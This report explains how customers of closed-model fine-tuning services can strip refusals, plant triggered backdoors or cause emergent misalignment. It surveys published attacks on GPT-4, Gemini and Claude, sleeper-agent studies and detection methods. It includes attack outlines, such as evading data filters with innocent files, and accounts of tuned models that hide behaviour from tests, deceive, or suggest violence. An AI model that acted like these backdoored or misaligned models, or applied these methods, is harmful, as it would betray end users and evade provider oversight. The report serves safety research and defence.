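# Malicious customers of fine-tuning services and safety arguments for closed AI models

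## How customers fine-tune a model whose weights they never see

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing AI model to a narrower job, such as sorting support tickets or writing in a company's house style. Some developers sell it as a service for models that they otherwise keep to themselves. The customer sends examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then pays to use the result. The developer has usually trained the model to decline dangerous requests, but the customer's training changes the same numbers inside the model, so it can undo some of that work, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have studied how much a malicious customer can achieve this way and which safeguards make it harder. Developers also have to show that they can justify the remaining risk.

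### Weights, refusals and who holds the model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token of a text (a short word or part of one). Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in text, measures the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. This first stage, called pre-training, uses an enormous amount of text and produces a model that can write code and explain chemistry. The model does not yet treat a question about nerve agents as more off-limits than a question about soap.

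Developers add that distinction afterwards, in a shorter round of training on sample conversations that rewards helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. Refusal training changes how the model uses its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place, so further training can make the model answer dangerous requests again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, reviews experiments on removing such safety behaviour and describes it as "shallow and cheaply reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

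Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, train them on anything, and leave out any filter the developer built around the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers or a partner's. Microsoft, for instance, documents its own version of one kind of fine-tuning on its Azure cloud.

A person with bad intentions may choose a closed model because it is more advanced than the open-weight alternatives, and because a fine-tuning service spares them the hardware. The lead is only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but that may be enough to matter to such a person. Keeping the weights private doesn't always protect the model. In one of the experiments that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* covers, researchers stripped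 the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service. According to the same review, the job is far cheaper with public weights, and nobody can reverse it once the weights are out.

### One job, from file to tuned model

OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The company is now closing the service in stages, but its documentation still describes each step of a fine-tuning job.

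OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to the default method, describes a file that the customer prepares, in which each line holds one example conversation: a user's message and the reply the customer would like the model to give. The file must have at least 10 lines. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples and advises customers to start with 50 well-made ones. These can come from old logs, from experts, or from a larger model whose best answers the customer collects to teach a smaller one. The low minimum matters for safety because a customer can also change a model's behaviour with a few dozen harmful examples.

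Once the customer has uploaded the file, they create the job by naming a base model, the file and a training method. The guide lists three base models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The base can also be a model that the customer has already tuned, so one job can build on another. The customer may then adjust a few settings:

- the number of epochs, meaning full passes through the file;
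- the batch size, meaning how many examples go into each update of the weights;
- a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights.

OpenAI's worked example uses ten questions about the weather in ten American cities to teach GPT-4.1 nano to respond to such questions by calling a weather-lookup function. The job made ten passes over the data with a batch size of one, for a total of a hundred updates, and took about fifteen minutes according to the timestamps in the job record. Larger files can take hours.

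The service automatically screens the training data before training begins. While the job runs, the customer can follow its progress, and at the end of every epoch the service saves a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model at that point. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs. A model can improve early on and then start to memorise the training file instead of learning anything general from it, which is called overfitting. Checkpoints let the customer go back to an earlier copy if this happens, but each one is also another model that could misbehave, which adds to the provider's risk.

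After training, OpenAI tests the tuned model for harmful answers and can block it. If the model passes, the customer receives a name for it that starts with "ft:" and uses that name in requests in place of the base model's name. The tuned model runs on OpenAI's servers, and the customer never receives its weights, only the text it produces in response to the text they send.

### Answers, ranked pairs and graders

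Services offer more than one way to say what the model should learn, and each asks the customer for something different.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies a file of example replies, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives each reply a higher probability. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p over the reply's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The method suits classification, fixed formats and tone, because the customer can show exactly what a good reply looks like.

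Preference fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons between replies. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a method in which each line of training data holds a prompt and two replies, one preferred and one not. Training raises the odds of the preferred reply over the other, relative to the model's odds before training. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour, and higher values keep it closer. Microsoft points out that many customers who struggle to write enough example answers already have preference data from user logs or A/B tests. OpenAI suggests running supervised fine-tuning first, then preference fine-tuning on the resulting model.

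Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a rule or program that scores each answer. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service draws several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A grader can check for an exact match, run code, or ask another model for a score. In OpenAI's example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether it picks the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half is GPT-4o's rating of its explanation, from 0 to 1.

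Reinforcement fine-tuning can make a model reliable at a task it occasionally gets right, but if the model never succeeds, no answer earns a good score and the training has nothing to reinforce. This limits how much skill a customer could add with it. OpenAI offered the method only for o4-mini, a reasoning model that it scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

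### What the customer controls and what the provider keeps

| Stage | The customer decides | The provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The examples, pairs or grader; the base model and method, from a list | The list itself; the power to reject a file |
| During training | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier; when to pause a reinforcement job | The optimiser, the training code and the machines |
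| After training | Which checkpoint to use; what instructions to send it; who can use the product built on it | The weights, the hosting, the usage logs, the safety tests and the shutdown date |

The optimiser is the algorithm that turns each measured error into a change in the weights. The customer can do little more than scale the optimiser's steps up or down. OpenAI's interface has no setting for freezing part of the network or editing weights directly, though anyone who has downloaded an open model can do both. A malicious customer has to work through the data, the grader and a few settings. The provider could change how the training runs, for instance to hold the model closer to its original behaviour, without involving the customer.

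Logs give the provider only a partial advantage. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. It keeps the data attached to a fine-tuning job until the customer deletes it. But some customers can get approval to keep the content of their requests out of the abuse-monitoring logs, so the provider may know more about how a customer trained a model than about how the customer then used it.

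Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reports that OpenAI owns the tuned models, that only the customer who supplied the data may use them, and that this customer may delete them at any time. The provider can also shut tuned models down, and routinely does so when it retires their base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. How much a shutdown helps against a malicious customer depends on timing, because the customer keeps any answers already saved.

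### Malicious customers, careless customers and end users

A malicious customer is a paying user who fine-tunes a model in order to cause harm or help others cause it. They may want the model to answer requests it used to refuse, or to become more skilled at something dangerous. They may also want to train it to behave harmfully and then use it in their own product, where it would harm the product's users.

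A careless customer can also end up with a less safe model without intending to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as an accident risk, noting that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets has weakened models' safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites experiments with the same result. Although the framework discusses open models, a closed model's weights respond to training in the same way. For example, a firm that tunes a model on thousands of polite, compliant customer-service replies may teach it to comply more generally and not think to check.

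An end user is someone who uses the customer's product, such as a member of the public typing into a shop's chatbot. End users can't upload training data or choose a base model. They can only write messages, so any weakness they exploit was already in the base model or was introduced by the customer. A customer's carelessness can lead to misuse, because a person with bad intentions who finds the weakened chatbot gets much of what a malicious customer would have had to pay for. OpenAI makes customers with reduced logging responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

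A provider has trouble telling the first two kinds of customer apart because it receives only a file and a payment, and neither shows the customer's intent. A safeguard that looks only for harmful material in the file will miss a careless customer whose data is harmless. Testing the tuned model's refusals can catch both kinds of customer, but it doesn't show which kind a customer is.

### Safety cases and risk thresholds

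A developer could argue that selling this access is acceptable by making a safety case, a format already used by engineers in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Its four parts are an objective that states what "safe enough" means, arguments that break that claim into smaller ones, evidence (such as test results and expert reviews) that supports the smaller claims, and a scope that specifies the system and conditions the case covers. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

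The objective usually contains a risk threshold, the level of expected harm above which the developer has said it will not deploy. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test of a language model could directly measure a probability that small, so the developer argues through intermediate claims, such as that the model cannot give useful help with any weapon capable of killing that many people.

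Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners who use them think they do. A safety case at least requires the developer to write down its assumptions, and fine-tuning casts doubt on several of them.

A safety case holds only within its scope. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the scope records how the developer trained the model, including the training meant to make it helpful and harmless, how people access it, and how staff learn of suspected misuse. A tuned model has had further training on data the case's writers never saw. The sketch includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and tools and for additional training, set at 10% of the computing power used in pre-training, and it requires a new case once the model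 has used up the buffer. A hundred updates on ten weather questions would use far less than that, as would most customers' jobs. By this measure, nearly every tuned model would still count as the original system, including one that had stopped refusing harmful requests after training on a handful of examples.

How much this matters depends on which safety argument the developer made. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause severe harm even without any safeguards. A developer who makes this argument properly will have tested a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, so a customer who removes refusals produces nothing the tests haven't already covered. It is still an open question whether fine-tuning could add skills that the tested version lacked. In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of serious harm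 and relies on refusals, filters and monitoring to keep the risk below the threshold. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A customer who removes the refusals from such a model removes part of what the safeguard argument depends on.

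Writing a separate safety case for each tuned model isn't practical when one service has hundreds of thousands of them. The developer can instead write one case for the whole service, but that case has to cover every model a customer could produce through it, including the most dangerous one that a determined and well-informed customer could get past the checks.

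## Removing refusals through a commercial service

A malicious customer may need only to remove a model's refusals, by training it to answer requests its developer taught it to decline. In October 2023, two months after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, researchers reported removing most of that model's refusals for less than twenty cents.

### Ten examples for under twenty cents

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. With an ordinary customer's access to OpenAI's service, they could upload example conversations and choose the number of training epochs.

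The researchers tried three kinds of training data. The first paired openly harmful requests with compliant answers. The second consisted of ten examples with no toxic wording, written to make the model more obedient. The third consisted of Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of ordinary instructions and answers that an honest customer might use.

To measure harm, the researchers wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. They had GPT-4 rate each of the model's answers from 1 to 5, given the request, the policy and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

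| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no toxic wording (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The researchers kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the change within each cell comes from the training.

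Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten times as many harmful examples added only three percentage points. As far as the researchers could tell, none of their files triggered OpenAI's data screening. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

The tuned models also answered kinds of request that the training files didn't contain. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team, takes this as a sign that the training uncovered behaviour the models already had rather than adding new behaviour. The brief concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than one would expect from its private weights.

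Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their harmfulness rate doesn't account for how much damage each answer could do.

### Why so little training is enough

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined what refusal training changes in a model and found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

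The researchers then tested the version of Llama 2 that had never had refusal training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its answers to begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text in pre-training that an answer that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

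Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability that a model writes a given harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening words) × P(the rest, given the opening words).

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, and the model looks safe to anyone who asks it harmful questions. But training does little to change the second factor. Example refusals written by people refuse from the start, so they don't teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning does little to teach this either, because it scores only the answers the model produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalised.

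The researchers checked whether real models had taken this shortcut by comparing the trained and untrained versions token by token on harmful answers. They measured the difference between the versions' predictions with KL divergence, the average of log(P/Q) weighted by P, where P and Q are the two versions' probabilities for each possible next token. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

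This helps explain why fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove refusals. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the sum of −log p over the words of the example answers, where p is the probability the model gives each word. If refusal training left a compliant opening word with a probability of one in a million and each later word with a probability of 0.9, the opening word would add 13.8 to that sum and each later word about 0.1. The first updates would therefore mostly make the opening more likely, and once the model starts to comply, it goes on to give the rest of the answer.

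When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

If a model's safety depends mostly on the opening words of its replies, protecting those words during tuning should preserve refusals, and in the 2024 tests it largely did. But *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a later attack that gets past defences of this kind. The 2024 team also trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. That model kept more of its safety when the team tuned it on innocent data, but harmful data still broke its safety, though less thoroughly in several tests. The dependence on opening words seems to be a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

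*RefusalGuard* (2026) tracks the internal patterns that normally lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests. After tuning on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated these patterns more weakly, and the patterns themselves had moved. The paper argues that ordinary forgetting doesn't fully explain this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a geometric mechanism for why refusals collapse so quickly and why the collapse is reversible. If the collapse is reversible, tuning probably disconnects the refusals without erasing what the model learned about which requests are dangerous.

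All of these measurements come from open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internals. The 2024 team chose Llama 2 and Gemma because it thought their refusal training was the closest available to what closed frontier models receive. Researchers, at least, still accept the explanation. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, treats the shallowness of current safety training as known.

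### Safety lost by accident

Some customers who tune a model on harmless data also weaken its refusals by accident, though less than malicious customers do. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo became roughly five times as likely to give a harmful answer after one pass over the Alpaca or Dolly dataset. The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with keeping it cautious. With every harmless dataset they examined, safety weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

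How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends heavily on the model and the data. The 2024 team tuned Llama 2 and Gemma on the same three harmless tasks: summarising chats, writing database queries and solving school maths problems. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after the chat summaries, 15.4% after the database queries and 3.3% after the maths problems. Gemma's rate started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9%.

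The effect of fine-tuning on GPT-4 also varied. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) at FAR AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tuned it on several innocent datasets. They sent each tuned model 520 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. One dataset raised the harmfulness rate from 0.8% to 1.3%, while the worst combination raised it to 80.8%.

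The researchers reached 80.8% only by adding a simple prompting step to each request. Untuned GPT-4 refused even with the extra step. Without that step, the most damaged model gave harmful answers to only 3.5% of requests, so an honest customer who tried a few harmful requests would probably not have noticed a problem.

There is a theoretical reason why short tests of harmless fine-tuning might understate its risks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates for a harmless task leave the safety-critical parts of a model alone only at the start, and that the curvature of the training problem then bends the updates towards those parts. Some researchers had argued that such updates should not affect those parts, since the two have little to do with each other. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for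 twice as long would do sixteen times the damage.

Measurements don't clearly support this. In the 2023 study, more passes over Alpaca did not always make the model more harmful, possibly because an overfitted model gives worse answers of every kind. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran many attacks under the same conditions and confirmed that harmless data alone can weaken refusals. They also found that attack success varied strongly between models and did not rise steadily with model size.

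*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model and that such examples can evade detection entirely. A malicious customer could exploit this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that harmless data could be used to attack a closed model whose provider screens only for openly harmful examples.

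*We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, FAR AI's plain-language summary by Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), gives a hypothetical example in which an honest developer fine-tunes GPT-4 for an app and accidentally makes it willing to help a drug smuggler plan a trip.

### Later tests on commercial services

OpenAI tightened its checks after the first results, and researchers kept testing them. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-4's refusals for an estimated cost of under $245. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models to refuse.) OpenAI added filters when the team reported this. A few weeks later, FAR AI found that OpenAI's filter blocked the dataset the team had used.

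In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got past OpenAI's checks on GPT-4 during early access that the company had given them for testing. FAR AI also ran the broadest test, in which Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for tuning. Their paper is called *Jailbreak-Tuning*, and a jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers it instead of refusing.

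| Date and researchers | Provider and model | Checks in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Zhan and colleagues | OpenAI: GPT-4 | OpenAI's own checks, with filters added after the report | Harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 requests, up from 6.8% |
| December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues | OpenAI: GPT-4 | Data filter | Filter rejected openly harmful files; innocent files passed, and harmful answers rose from 0.8% to as much as 80.8% with an extra prompting step |
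| June 2024, Halawi and colleagues | OpenAI: GPT-4 | OpenAI's existing safety checks | Model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time |
| July 2025, Murphy and colleagues | OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Data screening | Near-maximum harm scores |
| July 2025, Murphy and colleagues | Google: Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, on the Vertex AI cloud service | No screening of training data | Near-maximum harm scores |
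| July 2025, Murphy and colleagues | Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service | Data screening | Near-maximum harm scores |

The 2025 scores come from a test of 60 requests. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1, based on whether the tested model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most effective attack scored 0.8 or more, while strong jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on every model.

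The tuned models also kept most of their general ability. On a standard general-knowledge exam, three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did noticeably worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore say that releasing a tunable model also releases its "evil twin", and ask developers to show that a model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

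The checks have become stricter in at least one way. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects an entire job if its filter flags a single example, and that the filter caught the researchers' early attempts. A method that worked in 2023 may well fail today, and Zhan's stopped working within weeks, but nobody has shown that every such method now fails.

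### What the tests leave open

None of these experiments used a current frontier model. The newest OpenAI model in the table, GPT-4.1, is still the most capable one listed in OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, so the results apply to models that customers can tune. They are weaker evidence about stronger models, whose developers do not yet offer unrestricted fine-tuning, according to *Trojan-Speak* (2026). FAR AI's team thought newer models looked more vulnerable, but it compared only a few.

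The attackers were also professionals. Some had early access, and most knew the research on safety training well, so their results probably overstate what an ordinary criminal could do on a first attempt against a service with working filters. This expertise matters less once someone has developed a method. FAR AI's team needed about ten minutes of engineering time to produce a version of GPT-4.1 without refusals, and the whole job took less than an hour.

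Most of the harm scores come from another language model, which can assess whether an answer is direct and detailed but not whether it's correct. Murphy and colleagues say their test doesn't check whether answers were correct or complete, so a fine-tuned model could score close to 1 while giving instructions for a weapon that wouldn't work. The scores also don't measure capability uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that someone would gain from using the model.

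Zhan and colleagues instead had a person judge the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and their results depended heavily on the choice of requests. Untuned GPT-4 "failed" on four of the 59 requests, which asked for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails for payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. On 16 harder requests, the tuned model answered ten directly and the other six only after further prompting.

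According to the summary of FAR AI's 2023 work, fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards, but this widely repeated figure comes from a test of spreading misinformation about one politician. In the test of general refusals, OpenAI's filter rejected the openly harmful files.

None of these studies documents a crime committed with a tuned model. Researchers made every model studied, and FAR AI's drug smuggler is fictional. The lack of documented crimes is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using the services, because the researchers weren't looking for such cases and the providers hold the records that would reveal them.

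## Implanting harmful behaviour

Customers who remove a model's refusals usually want the answers for themselves, but a customer can also train a model to harm the people who use it. A company could, for example, put such a model inside a tax-advice app or a coding assistant. The product's users don't see the training file, so they can't tell that the company altered the model. They may trust the product more if they know that a well-known developer made the original.

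The company might train the model to behave harmfully only in response to a particular cue. Or it might train the model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, after which the model behaves worse in general. Li and colleagues classify attacks on fine-tuning by whether a cue controls the bad behaviour, and note that a single attack can have both effects.

### Behaviour that waits for a cue

Researchers call the cue a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a switch between two patterns of behaviour. In simplified form, with x standing for everything the model receives:

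- P(reply | x) = P_harmful(reply | x) if x contains the trigger;
- P(reply | x) = P_normal(reply | x) if it doesn't.

A test whose prompts never contain the trigger measures only P_normal. If the trigger turns up by chance in a share q of prompts, a test of n prompts has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)^n of including it. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 330 prompts, the number Qi and colleagues used, has about a 0.03% chance of including it.

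Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. According to Li and colleagues, triggers now range from single words to long passages and whole themes, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 50 million pairs. The customer also writes the instructions that accompany each request, so the trigger could appear in every conversation in the finished product but in none of the provider's tests.

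In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models like this, which they called sleeper agents, and tried to remove the hidden behaviour with ordinary safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often when the trigger was absent, and a tester could easily mistake this for progress.

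In the 2024 study, the Anthropic team planted the behaviour first and applied safety training afterwards. On a fine-tuning service, customers train the model after the developer has applied safety training, so a provider who wanted to remove harmful behaviour from a tuned model would have to add another round of safety training. The study's result suggests that the provider couldn't rely on that round to work.

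Later researchers implanted harmful behaviour through a commercial service. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes implanting hidden behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. Success depended mainly on the absolute number of harmful examples, so adding more harmless ones did little to weaken the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight attacks from earlier research, including one with a trigger, and all eight got past the existing checks. The tuned models looked relatively safe on a standard set of harmful requests, and misbehaved severely only when prompted in the way each attack required.

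Some newer methods look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, so a tester can sometimes extract fragments that contain the trigger. Microsoft's summary of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search easier than the arithmetic above implies. The resulting scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model, but the provider could.

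Whether it would catch a careful customer is less clear. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, but a backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code produces a different reply each time. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a detector that separated altered from clean language models almost perfectly in the laboratory, but again each trigger produced a fixed sentence. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods against several kinds of backdoor and concludes that some can flag an altered model but none reliably finds the backdoor itself. The search tends to find ordinary jailbreaks instead.

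### Narrow training that spreads

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained no examples of these behaviours.

Their training data paired programming requests with replies that contained security holes and no warning about them. They made two other files for comparison.

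| Training file | What the user asks for | What the reply contains | Broad misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary help with a program | Code with security holes, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure code | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for teaching | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The teaching file is the most informative because its replies are identical to the harmful replies in the first file, and only the requests differ. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can fit the teaching examples without any malice because the user asked for the flaws, whereas in the first file the assistant is sabotaging a user who trusted it.

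Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the widely quoted 20% rate of misaligned answers from the tuned GPT-4o comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with their own questions and still found a clear effect, which was largest for deception.

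Schreiber and Goldstein also tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and only two became reliably worse after the insecure version. This offers limited reassurance about closed models, because both affected models had more than 200 billion weights and the effect grew with size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four large models tested, including GPT-4.1. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models deteriorated, although some test questions concerned safety and harm and so overlapped with what the models had just learned.

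In one test, the model had to finish a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model tested, answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

Training data doesn't have to involve code to produce this effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about subjects ranging from health to car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than exaggerated ones, and they are also harder to spot when screening training files. The effect also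 appeared in o3-mini under reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, so a customer might cause it without supplying any bad examples.

### Why the bad behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues trace the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the subject of the customer's file to pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning can easily fit a file of bad advice by strengthening a character who gives bad advice on purpose, because this makes all the bad replies more likely at once. That character also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

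To check this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature that became more active after bad training responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the untuned GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions mostly stopped such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open-weight models and linked the features to web pages about villains and domination.

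*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though from a single open model of moderate size. It identifies a small set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

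Other researchers attribute the misalignment to erosion of the developer's safety training, an explanation given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Schreiber and Goldstein's data give this some support, since the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues also tuned a helpful-only GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so lost refusals can't be the whole explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions the label and criticises earlier explanations for relying only on interpretability tools. If the base model already represents bad code and bad conduct as similar, the spread from one to the other is ordinary generalisation.

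Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. In their open models it appeared late, after the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task, so stopping early usually avoided it. They couldn't stop training early with GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of task performance. These measures help honest customers, but a malicious customer can train for longer. Stopping early also failed for models trained on the reckless medical advice, where misalignment set in well before the model had learned the task.

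### When harmless data hides the problem

Mixing in good examples, or adding them afterwards, seems to reduce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that these methods can leave some misalignment hidden. They used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that resembled the coding examples, the rates reached 25% and 43%.

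The format of the bad examples became a trigger in these models, although nobody had planted one. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching file had a similar flaw. They passed the standard questions, as in 2025, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt had an educational framing like the one in training. GPT-4o barely showed this effect, and models trained on secure code didn't show it at all.

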